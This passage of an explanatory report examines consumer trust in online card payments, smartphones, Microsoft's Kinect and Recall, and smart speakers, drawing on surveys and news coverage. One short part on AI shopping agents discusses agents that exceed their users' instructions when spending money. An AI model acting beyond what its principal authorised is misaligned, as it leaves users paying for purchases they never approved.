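These results suggest that ratings helped, but perhaps more by keeping most sellers honest than by informing buyers. Buyers rated sellers negatively only about 1 percent of the time, and a seller with no record still sold more than half of the lots. Buyers could afford to take that chance on $15 postcards, and ratings might matter more for expensive goods, although the 15 earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues reviewed disagree about the size of the effect.

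### Trusting the bank instead of the shop

Some buyers relied on a company they already knew. In a study of about 4,000 responses to a Georgia Tech web survey, people who trusted banks, card companies and other intermediaries saw less risk in buying online (University at Buffalo, *Study Shows Perceived Risk of Online Credit Purchases Linked to Trust*, 2002). Services such as PayPal let buyers give their card number to one company, which paid the seller without sharing the number. Escrow services, which held the money until the buyer accepted the goods, offered more protection, but eBay users rarely used them.

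| Risk to the buyer | Main safeguard | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thief intercepts the card number | Encryption | Card issuer or shop |
| Thief steals it from the shop's records | Liability cap, zero-liability policies | Card issuer or shop |
| Seller does not send the goods | Disputed-charge rules, ratings | Seller or card issuer |
| Shop passes on personal information | The shop's own privacy policy | Buyer |

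For the first three risks, buyers who trusted their bank to correct the bill could order from a shop they knew nothing about. This explains how online buying could grow while most people still disliked entering their card number in a form.

It is harder to say how much of the growth the guarantees caused, because nobody ran an experiment that gave them to some shoppers and withheld them from others. The legal $50 cap was 27 years old when Hoffman and her colleagues found that only a tenth of web users had bought anything online, so the cap alone was not enough. Forrester's respondents also became much more comfortable before Visa and MasterCard dropped the $50 charge. Familiarity clearly contributed, as the smartphone analogy predicts. But people became familiar with online shopping under a rule that limited their losses from fraud, and they might have lost confidence if many losses had not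 been refunded.

Hoffman and her colleagues had instead recommended that websites ask permission before using customers' data, and thought federal regulation would probably be needed. Online buying more than doubled by 2007 without a general federal privacy law, so shoppers did not insist that the last risk in the table be addressed, which is another case of the privacy paradox.

### AI products with a comparable guarantee

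The closest AI equivalent covers shopping agents, AI programs that buy things on a user's behalf. In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first commitment of its kind in the industry. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, eligible customers will not pay for an agent's errors if they authorised the agent, the agent is registered with the company, and it sent American Express an authenticated record of what they wanted. When the company announced the plan, it was still working on the specifications for registering agents, and Fortune (2026) described the use of such agents as relatively limited.

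The older card protections do not fit AI agents well because they protect people against strangers. Under the CFPB's comments, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting the charges. The law may treat an AI agent in much the same way. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that a credit card payment is arguably authorised even when the agent exceeded its instructions, although the customer may still be able to dispute goods they did not accept.

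Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial data, said that liability is "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it among themselves (Fortune (2026)). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. JPMorgan Chase has responded by blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

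*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that payment companies are competing to set the standards while many consumers are wary of letting an agent spend their money. If the history of online shopping is a guide, a clear promise to pay for agents' mistakes could persuade some of them. But customers would give up some privacy. American Express, for example, can honour its promise only if the agent sends it a record of what the customer asked for.

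### Whether a privacy loss can be refunded

Card fraud is unusually easy to put right. It appears on a statement with a date and an amount, and once the bank has returned the money, the customer is roughly where they started. A person whose recorded conversation has reached a stranger may never find out. If they do, nobody can make the stranger forget it, and there is no agreed price for the harm. Zou estimates that chatbot users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, but that is a price for preventing exposure. Someone whose confession had already been read might want far more in compensation.

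Companies sometimes pay people for privacy losses, as in the legal settlements over voice recordings. Financial losses, such as money stolen with leaked personal details, can be refunded almost like a bad card charge. For other losses, a payment compensates the victim but doesn't undo the harm. Most of the web users Hoffman and her colleagues studied did not want money for their data.

A payment could still be useful as an incentive. Besides refunding customers, the card rules gave issuers and shops a reason to prevent fraud, because every fraud cost them money. If the maker of an always-on device owed a fixed sum for each recording that reached the wrong person, it would have a similar reason to record less and delete sooner, even if the sum never made up for the exposure. But someone would have to discover the leak, which is much harder than spotting a strange charge on a bill. It would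 be harder still for a bystander, who has no account with the maker and may not know that the recording exists.

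## The smartphone

The share of American adults who own a smartphone rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 91 percent in 2025, despite several scandals over how phones and apps used people's information. None of the scandals had a clear effect on ownership. But many people refused particular apps, and when Apple required apps to ask permission to track people in 2021, most of those asked said no.

### How smartphones spread, and why people bought them

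The table sets the main scandals beside figures from Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership*.

| Survey | Adults who own a smartphone | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% | News of the iPhone's hidden location file (April 2011) |
| February 2012 | 45% | News that the app Path copied address books (February 2012) |
| December 2012 | 45% | |
| May 2013 | 56% | |
| December 2014 | 59% | Edward Snowden's disclosures (from June 2013) |
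| April 2015 | 67% | |
| November 2016 | 77% | |
| February 2019 | 81% | Reports that carriers sold location data (2018–2019) |
| February 2021 | 85% | |
| September 2023 | 90% | Apple's tracking rule (April 2021) |
| June 2025 | 91% | Fines for the carriers (April 2024) |

The Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone until 2021 and then changed its methods, so part of the rise from 85 to 90 percent may be due to that change. Pew reports that its latest figure comes from a survey of 5,022 adults and has a margin of error of 1.9 points.

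Most buyers were replacing a phone they already had. When Pew first measured smartphone ownership separately, 83 percent of adults owned a mobile phone of some kind (Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*). Among owners of simpler phones who were getting a new phone, 38 percent got a smartphone in April 2011 and 47.5 percent did a year later (Comscore's *The Great American Smartphone Migration*).

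Buyers chose phones for what the phones could do. In *Network quality remains top consideration when buying a smartphone*, Reed (2011) reports a Comscore survey in which American smartphone users rated the importance of several factors from 1 to 10. Network quality scored 8.2, the operating system 8, apps 7.6 and the brand name 7.0. Of the 8,736 owners in J.D. Power's *Social Networking and Gaming Applications Driving Smartphone Usage and Revenue* (2012), 47 percent had chosen their phone mainly for particular features, such as the camera, and 19 percent for its price. Carriers discounted phones heavily, and 22 percent of these owners had paid nothing for theirs. In Google's *Wireless Shopper Study* (2013), 668 people explained why they had bought a mobile phone. Forty-two percent were due an upgrade, 35 percent wanted the latest technology, 19 percent had found the best deal and 17 percent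 wanted a better network.

The reasons these firms published don't include privacy, but their surveys may not have offered it as an answer. Google wrote its study for companies that advertise phones, and those companies had little use for a figure on people who avoided smartphones out of distrust.

### What people learned about their phones

In April 2011 Alasdair Allan and Pete Warden announced that iPhones were keeping a hidden record of where they had been. According to Allan and Warden (2011), the file could contain tens of thousands of timestamped coordinates going back about a year. It was unencrypted, and the phone copied it to any computer the owner synced it with, so a suspicious spouse with access to that computer could have read it. Allan and Warden found no evidence that the data went anywhere else, and they told readers not to panic.

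Engadget's *The iPhone tracking fiasco and what you can do about it* (2011) pointed out that forensic experts had been studying the file since the previous summer and that two of them had published a book about it. In *Apple and Location-Tracking* (2011), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin thought the threat was overhyped but objected that owners did not know the file existed and that Apple had not explained its purpose.

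Apple (2011) replied a week later that it was not tracking anyone. It said the file was part of a database of Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers that helps a phone find its position quickly, and that some of the towers could be more than a hundred miles away. Apple said the phone needed no more than seven days of data and blamed a bug for storing a year's worth. It blamed another bug for the file continuing to grow after the owner had turned location services off. Apple promised an update within weeks to shrink the file, stop copying it to computers and delete it when location services were off. The worry had some basis, because a list of nearby hotspots still shows roughly where someone has been, but nobody showed that the file had hurt anyone.

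The next scandal involved Path, a social network app. In February 2012 a developer showed that it was copying its users' contacts to its servers (Arun Thampi's *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers* (2012)). Path's chief executive answered that the upload helped people find their friends. The company soon apologised and released a version that asked first, as did Hipster, another app that had been doing the same thing (BBC News' *iPhone apps Path and Hipster offer address-book apology* (2012)).

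The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later charged that Path had taken contacts even from users who had not chosen to search their contacts for friends. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. In a 2013 settlement, Path agreed to independent privacy assessments every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000, but that was for collecting information from about 3,000 children without their parents' consent. The people listed in users' contacts received neither a warning nor any money.

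Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, began leaking the agency's documents in June 2013. According to *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015), they showed that American phone companies had to give customers' call records to the government every day, and that the NSA could gather details such as a user's age and location through apps. These disclosures were mainly about the government, so an iPhone owner could be angry with the NSA without thinking any worse of Apple.

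Phone carriers also sold access to their customers' location data. Journalists reported in 2018 and 2019 that the data passed through a chain of resellers and that bounty hunters could buy it. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, fined the major carriers, charging AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026)). AT&T's fine equaled about four hours of its 2023 revenue, which was more than $120 billion.

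Both companies argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power by eight votes to one (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies*). But it did so because the orders had not yet obliged the carriers to pay, so a carrier can refuse to pay until the government takes it to court. This response was much slower than Apple's fix for the location file, which took weeks, even though the breach was more serious.

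### Refusing an app and keeping the phone

Pew Research Center's *Privacy and Data Management on Mobile Devices* (2012) reports on a telephone survey of 2,254 adults in March and April 2012, within two months of the news about Path. Among people who used apps, 54 percent had decided against installing one after discovering how much personal information they would have to share. Thirty percent had removed an app for a similar reason, and 57 percent had done at least one of the two. A third of smartphone owners had turned off location tracking, and iPhone and Android owners were equally likely to refuse apps.

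These figures include anyone who remembered ever turning down a single app, so someone who refused one game and installed thirty others is among the 54 percent. Still, they show how people could act on distrust without giving up the phone. Refusing an app was usually easy because another app did the same job, whereas doing without a phone meant losing calls, maps and email.

People reacted similarly to Snowden's disclosures. Shelton and colleagues surveyed 475 adults around the end of 2014, and 87 percent had heard at least a little about the surveillance programs. Of those who had, 34 percent had taken at least one step to shield their information from the government. Seventeen percent had changed their privacy settings on social media, 15 percent had avoided certain apps and 13 percent had uninstalled some. Fifteen percent had changed how they used their mobile phones at least somewhat.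 The margin of error was 5.6 points, so the smaller figures are rough.

Two-thirds of those who knew about the programs had therefore taken none of the listed steps. In WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, Mary Madden of Pew said that so few used stronger protection, such as encryption, because some did not want to look suspicious and others did not feel expert enough or did not have the time.

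### Whether the scandals show in the ownership curve

In Pew's series, smartphone ownership stayed between 43 and 46 percent from February to December 2012, after the news about Path, and between 53 and 59 percent from Snowden's disclosures until December 2014. At first glance, both periods look like the effect of a scandal.

Comparing smartphone ownership with a projection of its earlier growth can be misleading. Ownership rose 21 points in the 24 months before May 2013, to 56 percent, or 0.875 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 73 percent 19 months later (56 + 19 × 0.875). It actually reached 59 percent, so one could claim that Snowden's disclosures reduced ownership by 14 points, or more than 30 million customers. That is hard to believe when only 15 percent of people who had heard of the surveillance programs had noticeably changed how they used their phones.

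The flat stretches have more ordinary explanations. Growth tends to slow once the keenest buyers have bought. Both stretches also ended over a Christmas season, when many people get new phones. Ownership jumped from 59 to 67 percent between December 2014 and April 2015, although little had happened to restore trust. The measurements were also noisy. A survey of 2,254 people has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2). In September 2012, 5 percent of adults did not know whether their phone was a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center (2012).

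The scandals may have slowed smartphone adoption even though the curve kept rising. One percent of American adults was about 2.4 million people in 2013, so a scandal could have put off two million buyers, or made several million wait a year, without being visible in Pew's figures.

What the curve lacks is a comparison group, meaning similar people who never heard about the scandal and whose purchases would show what would have happened without it. There was no such group for Snowden, because nearly everyone had heard of the programs. Pew's series has no figure from before the news of the location file either, since it starts a month later. Google's *Mobile Internet & Smartphone Adoption* (2011) does cover the months before and after, in telephone surveys of 2,000 people per country:

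| Country | January–February 2011 | September–October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 45% |
| France | 27% | 38% |
| Germany | 18% | 23% |
| Japan | 6% | 17% |

Ownership rose in all five countries, but the iPhone was on sale in all of them, so none can serve as the comparison. Rival phones might be a better one. Reed reports that at the end of 2010 the iPhone had 25 percent of American smartphone users, behind BlackBerry and Android. Buyers angry with Apple therefore had alternatives, and a sharp fall in iPhone sales relative to the others would have been fair evidence that the file mattered. But researchers soon found that Android phones also stored recent locations. New models and changes of carrier also move sales far more than a week of bad news does, and Verizon had started selling the iPhone only two months before the news.

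### Experiments on what people do about privacy

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who gets which treatment, which gives them a comparison group. The best-known experiments on the privacy paradox, the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they do, took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2014 a student project there offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin, a digital currency. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker built several experiments into the sign-up and circulated their results in 2017. The final version, with a fourth author, is *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

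In the first experiment, the researchers asked students for the email addresses of five friends and offered some of the students, chosen at random, a free pizza to share. Students who wanted to protect their friends could give invalid addresses. The pizza offer sharply reduced the share who did so, even though many students had said they cared about privacy.

The second concerned small amounts of effort. To receive the bitcoin, a student had to choose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. If a company runs the wallet, it can see what its customers spend, and the government can ask it for the records. If the student runs the wallet alone, no company sees the spending, but bitcoin transactions go on a public ledger that anyone can try to match to a person. The researchers had already asked students how they felt about these kinds of exposure, so they could tell which wallet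 suited each student's stated preferences.

They then listed the wallets in random order. The order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Explaining the trade-offs did not make students more likely to follow those preferences. In a third test, reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made students less likely to guard against surveillance.

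The experiment covered all 4,494 MIT undergraduates, according to a summary by Athey and colleagues. Because the assignment was random, it is hard to dispute that pizza and list order changed what students did. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

I think the results are weaker evidence about how much people value privacy. A friend's university email address is not much of a secret, and someone who gives it away for pizza may still guard their medical records. The students were also giving away their friends' privacy, which is closer to what an owner of camera glasses does to a bystander than to what a phone owner does with their own data. And if the order of a list can change which wallet a student picks, the choice reveals little about what the student wants. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* lists several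 other studies in which people who said they cared about privacy gave up data for little or nothing, but notes that academics and policymakers still disagree about how privacy concerns affect what people share.

### Why concerned people kept their phones

The simplest explanation is that people don't care about privacy. They tell pollsters they do because it sounds sensible, then act on what matters to them, such as a pizza or a better phone. The MIT results fit this explanation, but it doesn't account for the 57 percent of app users who had refused or removed an app.

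Another explanation is that people don't know what is happening or what they can do about it. iPhone owners could hardly object to a hidden file. After the Snowden leaks, 54 percent of Americans thought it would be difficult to find tools that would make them more private online and on their phones, and 39 percent did not know about anonymity software such as Tor. However, the MIT students who were told about the trade-offs did no better, so information alone may not be enough. Similarly, Zou found that chatbot users who knew more about the company's policy behaved only slightly more protectively.

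Resigned people care about their privacy and know enough about it, but think it is too late to protect it. In an earlier Pew survey that Shelton and colleagues cite, 91 percent of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information, and 61 percent said they would like to do more to protect theirs. People who think companies already have all their data have little reason to turn down another app.

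Finally, people may have had no alternative. All the major carriers sold location data, so switching from AT&T to Verizon would not have helped. A phone also has to connect to nearby cell towers to work, so its carrier always knows roughly where it is. Allan and Warden made this point in 2011 when they compared the iPhone's file with the records that carriers had always held.

One person can be resigned about their carrier, ignorant of what an app does and indifferent to a leaked email address. But these explanations predict different behaviour when refusing becomes easy and free. People who had stayed only because refusing was hard or pointless should start to refuse, while indifferent people would have no reason to. Apple ran a very large test of this in 2021, though without a control group.

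### When phones began to ask

In 2011 Apple already required apps to ask before using a phone's location, but it had no such rule for contacts. After the news about Path, members of Congress asked why. Apple promised that apps would need "explicit user approval" for contact data too (Creative Bloq's *Apple to enforce opt-in for contact data uploads*), and it added the prompt in its next operating system later in 2012. Google's Android at first listed an app's permissions when someone installed it, and users had to accept all of them or do without the app. From 2015 they could decide on each permission when the app needed it.

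Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could generally read this code unless the owner had blocked it in the settings. That month, Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking the owner across other companies' apps and websites. If the owner refuses, the app does not get the code.

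Several firms that measure app use estimated what share of users allowed tracking after Apple's changes. Flurry found that about 4 percent of American users and 12 percent of users worldwide allowed it in the first weeks. Adjust put the share at 16 percent in May 2021 and 25 percent a year later, and AppsFlyer's estimates were above 40 percent. The estimates vary so much because the firms cover different apps and count users differently, but in all of them more people refused than agreed. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

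Indifference does not explain these refusals well. More likely, many people had objected to tracking all along but had not known how to stop it or had not thought it worth the trouble. Apple made refusing as easy as agreeing, and small differences in effort matter a lot, as the MIT wallet experiment showed.

But the question was not neutral. It used the word "track", which few people like, and refusing had no visible downside. An experiment with cookie banners, which ask whether a website may store data about its visitors, gave a different result. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found that users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design did not push them either way. Users chose an option much less often when it took extra clicks to reach, and many closed the banner without choosing, which left the decision to the default. Perhaps people mind cookies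 less than tracking by apps, or perhaps they are tired of banners and want to read the page. Neither a refusal on an iPhone nor a click on a banner shows how much someone would pay to avoid being tracked.

Apple's rule also left a lot of data collection in place. A company can still use what it learns within its own apps, and researchers at Oxford found in 2022 that apps contained about as many tracking libraries (code that sends data to other companies) as before the rule. France's competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros in 2025 because it thought the way Apple applied the rule was unfair to smaller publishers. A prompt also protects only the phone's owner, so when an app asks for contacts, the people in the address book have no say.

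After Apple introduced its rule, people kept buying phones and worrying about their data. Smartphone ownership rose from 81 to 90 percent between 2019 and 2023, while the share of Americans who told Pew they were concerned about how companies use their data went from 79 to 81 percent. The smartphone is therefore weak evidence that concern fades with use, and better evidence that sales depend little on concern, at least for a product people find hard to do without. Where worry did lead to a remedy, as with the location file, contacts and tracking, Apple changed its software after people complained. That is closer to Henwood's account, in which alarm helps reduce the danger, than to Bosworth's "social learning".

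### AI features on phones

Samsung and Apple began building generative AI into their phones in 2024, with tools that summarise messages, rewrite text and edit photographs. Few people seem to buy a phone for these tools. In a 2025 survey for the technology site CNET, 11 percent of American smartphone owners said they would upgrade for AI features, down from 18 percent a year earlier. Price and battery life were the most common reasons to upgrade. About three in ten did not find AI on phones helpful, half were unwilling to pay extra for it, and about four in ten had privacy concerns, up from about a third in 2024.

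The low interest could reflect weak features more than distrust. Early versions made obvious mistakes, and Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after some were false. In 2012, by contrast, nearly half of smartphone owners told J.D. Power that they had chosen their phone mainly for particular features. The survey questions differ, but features such as cameras and social networking were a reason to buy a phone then, and AI is not yet one for most people.

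People may still use AI on their phones because Google's Gemini comes with many Android phones. But neither Gottfried and colleagues nor Zou separated phone use from computer use, so their surveys can't show how many people use Gemini because it came with their phone.

People who need a phone will get AI along with it, as they got cameras in 2006, so sales of AI phones will be a poor measure of whether buyers trust AI. A better measure would be how many owners turn the features on, or leave them on, when prompted. But the permission prompts that worked for contacts and tracking each covered one app and one kind of data. An assistant that answers questions about someone's life needs their messages, calendar and photographs together, and other people wrote much of what it reads there.

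## Microsoft's Kinect and Recall

Microsoft has twice announced an always-on device or feature that people would get whether or not they asked for it, then made it optional after they objected. Kinect, which put a camera and microphones under the television, has been discontinued, though distrust was only one of its problems. Recall, which takes regular screenshots of a computer's display, is under review.

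### The console that needed its camera

Microsoft released the first Kinect in November 2010 as an accessory for the Xbox 360 games console. It tracked players' movements so that they could play without a controller, and it sold 8 million units in 60 days. Those buyers evidently did not mind a camera in the living room, but they had chosen to pay for one.

In May 2013 Microsoft announced the Xbox One, which would come with a new Kinect sensor and would not run unless the sensor was plugged in. The new Kinect could see in the dark and estimate a player's heart rate from the colour of their face. While the console was on standby, the microphones listened for the words "Xbox on". Peter Schaar, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, objected that the console would record data such as a player's reaction times and emotional states, process it on a remote server and possibly pass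 it on.

Microsoft answered in early June that the console did not record or upload conversations, and that data such as heart rates would not leave it without the player's permission. That same week, newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's documents, one of which listed Microsoft as the first company to join an NSA program for collecting data from internet firms.

In August, less than three months after the announcement, Marc Whitten of the Xbox team said the console would work with Kinect unplugged and that owners could switch the sensor off in the settings. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 with a Kinect still in every box. The following June, Microsoft began selling a version without it for $399 instead of $499.

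### Privacy, price and games

People often tell this as a story about privacy, but the Xbox One had several other problems, and Microsoft dealt with them at different times:

| Objection | When Microsoft dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The console had to connect to the internet every 24 hours, and Microsoft limited the resale of games | June 2013 |
| The console would not run without Kinect | August 2013 |
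| It cost $100 more than Sony's PlayStation 4 | June 2014 |
| Kinect took up some of the graphics power that games could have used | June 2014 |

Sony charged $399 for its console, $100 less than Microsoft, and sold a camera separately. By April 2014 it had sold 7 million PlayStation 4s, while Microsoft had shipped 5 million Xbox Ones to shops. Buyers worried about privacy had been able to leave the Kinect in its box since launch, so privacy concerns cannot explain much of that gap. Those buyers still had to pay the extra $100. Microsoft probably let people unplug the sensor because of privacy complaints, but it stopped including the sensor because of weak sales.

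Microsoft reported that its American console sales more than doubled from May to June 2014, when it began selling a cheaper version without the camera. The increase is weak evidence for the effect of either the lower price or the camera's removal, because both changes came at once. Microsoft had also announced the new version in mid-May, so some people must have waited until June to buy, which made the increase look larger.

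Distrust may still have reduced sales. Someone who read in May 2013 that the camera was compulsory may never have heard about the change in August, and paying $100 for a camera that will go unused is annoying.

Microsoft had defended bundling Kinect with the console by arguing that developers would make games for a sensor that every owner had. After Kinect became optional in June 2014, developers could no longer count on that, so few made games for it, and new owners had little reason to buy one. The redesigned console of 2016 had no port for it. In October 2017 Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped making Kinect, after selling about 35 million across both versions. The consoles it released in 2020 do not support the sensor.

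A few days after that confirmation, Apple began selling the iPhone X, which unlocks by scanning its owner's face with a depth camera. Apple had bought PrimeSense, the company behind the first Kinect's sensor, in 2013. People accepted much the same technology within a few years, which defenders of the smartphone analogy can cite in its favor. But the iPhone's camera had an obvious daily use, and Apple kept the face data on the phone and let owners use a passcode instead.

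### How Recall works

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Every few seconds Recall takes a screenshot, which Microsoft calls a snapshot. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the software converts the text and images in the snapshots into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for things with similar meanings. If the owner types "the green chair I looked at last week", Recall can convert that into a vector and find the snapshots with the closest vectors, even if the word "chair" never appeared on the screen.

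Recall stores and processes its snapshots on the user's computer. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft promised that it does not receive the snapshots, share them with other companies or train AI on them. Recall users therefore have to trust Microsoft with less than ChatGPT users have to trust OpenAI with. But they have to trust that nobody else will get access to a record of nearly everything they have done on the computer, including other people's emails and photographs.

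Regulators asked about Recall within days. The UK Information Commissioner's Office said it was making enquiries with Microsoft, according to BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, told Fortune (2024) that it had also contacted the company. Microsoft told the BBC that Recall was an "optional experience" and that a hacker would need physical access to the computer, and would have to unlock it and sign in, before seeing any screenshots.

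At first, "optional" meant that owners could turn Recall off. Duo's *After Backlash, Microsoft Recall Will be Disabled by Default* confirms that Microsoft originally planned to have it on by default.

### The weakness and the delay

Researchers soon contradicted Microsoft's assurance about hackers. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text it had read from the screen in a poorly protected form that was easy to steal. Microsoft had also admitted that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers, according to TechRadar's *Windows Recall will no longer be enabled by default*.

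Like the iPhone's hidden location file, Recall's data was unsafe even though it stayed off the maker's servers, and it revealed far more than a list of nearby cell towers.

On 7 June, eleven days before Recall was due out, Microsoft said it would be off unless the owner turned it on. The company wrote that people would have to trust Recall to get its full value, whereas Amy Webb said at CES that people buy for convenience. On 13 June Microsoft postponed the general release and decided to give Recall to volunteer testers first. They did not get it until 22 November, when Microsoft announced the preview in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The general release followed on 25 April 2025, ten months late, according to Microsoft's list of Recall announcements for administrators.

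| | As first planned | As released |
|---|---|---|
| Setting on a new computer | On | Off unless the owner turns it on |
| Text read from the screen | Poorly protected | Encrypted |
| Opening the record | Signing in to the computer was enough | Owner must also confirm their identity, normally by face or fingerprint |
| Passwords and card numbers | Not hidden | A filter, on by default, removes some of them |
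| Removing Recall | Owner could turn it off | Owner can also uninstall it |

Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key and keeps the keys in a protected part of the computer. To search, the owner looks into the camera or touches the fingerprint reader. The computer decrypts what is needed for the search, and this access expires after a while. Microsoft said its security team had spent months trying to break in and that it had hired an outside firm to try as well.

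An employer can block Recall on work computers but cannot turn it on for an employee. This limit matters because a suspicious manager would find a searchable record of an employee's screen very useful.

The fear was well founded, since researchers found the flaw in working software. No customer had lost data to it, because Microsoft had not released Recall. The case fits Tim Henwood's account, in which the alarm itself helps prevent the harm, so the lack of victims does not make it another baseless technology panic. Regulators had asked questions, but Microsoft credited its customers' feedback for the changes.

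### Objections after the release

Making Recall opt-in protects the computer's owner, but people who send the owner messages have no say. If someone sends a message set to disappear after an hour and the recipient uses Recall, a snapshot of the message may stay on the recipient's computer for months.

In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall on Windows 11. Recall skips material protected by digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films, so Signal applied the same protection to its own window. The block is on by default, and users who want to take screenshots have to turn it off. Signal's developers complained that Microsoft had given app developers no proper tool for keeping their windows out of Recall, and that the workaround could interfere with software such as screen readers, which blind people use. In July 2025 the web browser Brave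 and the ad blocker AdGuard also added blocks.

Security researchers are not entirely satisfied either. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported in September 2026 that a researcher who had broken into the original version had also accessed data in the rebuilt one. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that Recall was working as designed. The disagreement is partly about what the protection is supposed to cover, and an ordinary owner cannot judge who is right.

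### How many people use it

Microsoft has not published how many people turn Recall on. The BL:UF puts the share of Windows 11 computers that can run it below 10 percent, which sets an upper limit on its use. One firm estimated in 2022 that about a quarter of iPhone users allowed tracking. If the same share of people with compatible computers turned Recall on, fewer than 2.5 percent of Windows 11 computers would be using it. The comparison is loose because Recall offers users something in return, while tracking by advertisers mostly does not.

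Other evidence also suggests low use of Recall. In January 2026, unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's plans said the company considered it a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name (Windows Central's *You won*). Microsoft has not confirmed this.

Copilot+ PCs have not done well either. According to *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (Helm, 2026), financial results for the 2025 holiday season confirmed that neither they nor Windows' AI features had increased sales of Windows on new computers. *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label* (Bowden, 2026) reports that Microsoft no longer uses the Copilot+ PC name for its new Surface computers, although they support the same features. Bowden argues that Recall "pretty much tarnished" the brand (quoted in Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off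 Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?*, 2026).

Helm, an analyst who follows Microsoft, thinks people want Windows to be fast, reliable and unobtrusive. He notes that no new technology since the internet has done much for PC sales. Distrust could also have played a part, but Helm's explanation would apply even if Recall had been perfectly secure. As with Kinect, the sales figures cannot distinguish distrust from lack of interest.

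### What the default decides

In a hypothetical group of owners, 10 percent want Recall enough to turn it on, 30 percent dislike it enough to turn it off, and 60 percent never touch the setting. If Recall were on by default, 70 percent would use it, compared with 10 percent if it were off by default. The owners' opinions are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures trust.

The psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein showed how strong this effect can be in a 2003 experiment on organ donation. They asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in. A third group had to choose with nothing selected in advance, and 79 percent agreed. The opt-in rule therefore hid that most people in the experiment were willing to be donors.

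Low use of Recall could similarly understate people's willingness to use it. However, the computer asks new owners about Recall during set-up, much as an iPhone asks about tracking, so they do not have to find it in a menu. If most of them decline, that is better evidence of what they want than failure to turn on a setting they never saw, though some people click past every set-up question.

Making a feature opt-in removes the objection that people are being recorded without having agreed, but the company loses the users who would have left it on without thinking about it. Makers of doorbell cameras have sometimes turned new features on by default instead. The loss was worse for Kinect because fewer users also meant fewer games. Recall does not depend on other companies to make software for it, so it can survive with a small number of enthusiasts.

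Microsoft is now testing an app called Project Pantheon, or Context Vault, according to Huculak (2026) in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. The app saves only the pages, files and recordings its user selects, and lets them search the collection with AI. It takes no automatic screenshots. Microsoft has not announced the app or said that it will replace Recall.

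Pantheon lets people choose what to collect, but they may have less control than with Recall over where the data goes. Recall records almost everything and keeps it on the computer, while the test version of Pantheon can use AI models on remote servers and let other companies' AI tools read the collection. Under contextual integrity, the new recipients could be the bigger change. First reactions were still rather negative, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, even though people have to install the app and add the content themselves.

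Other companies are still pursuing the idea behind Recall. In August 2026, OpenAI added Computer History to ChatGPT on the Mac, a feature that lets the chatbot remember what users do on their computers. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compared it to Recall and asked whether it would face the same backlash.

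## Smart speakers

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Echo with Alexa or Apple's HomePod with Siri. Since Amazon released the Echo in late 2014, people have worried that smart speakers record conversations not meant for them. They do, though usually for only a few seconds at a time. In 2019 owners learned that company staff and contractors listened to some recordings. Ownership in the United States kept rising for about two more years, then stalled at roughly a third of adults.

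### From the wake word to the server

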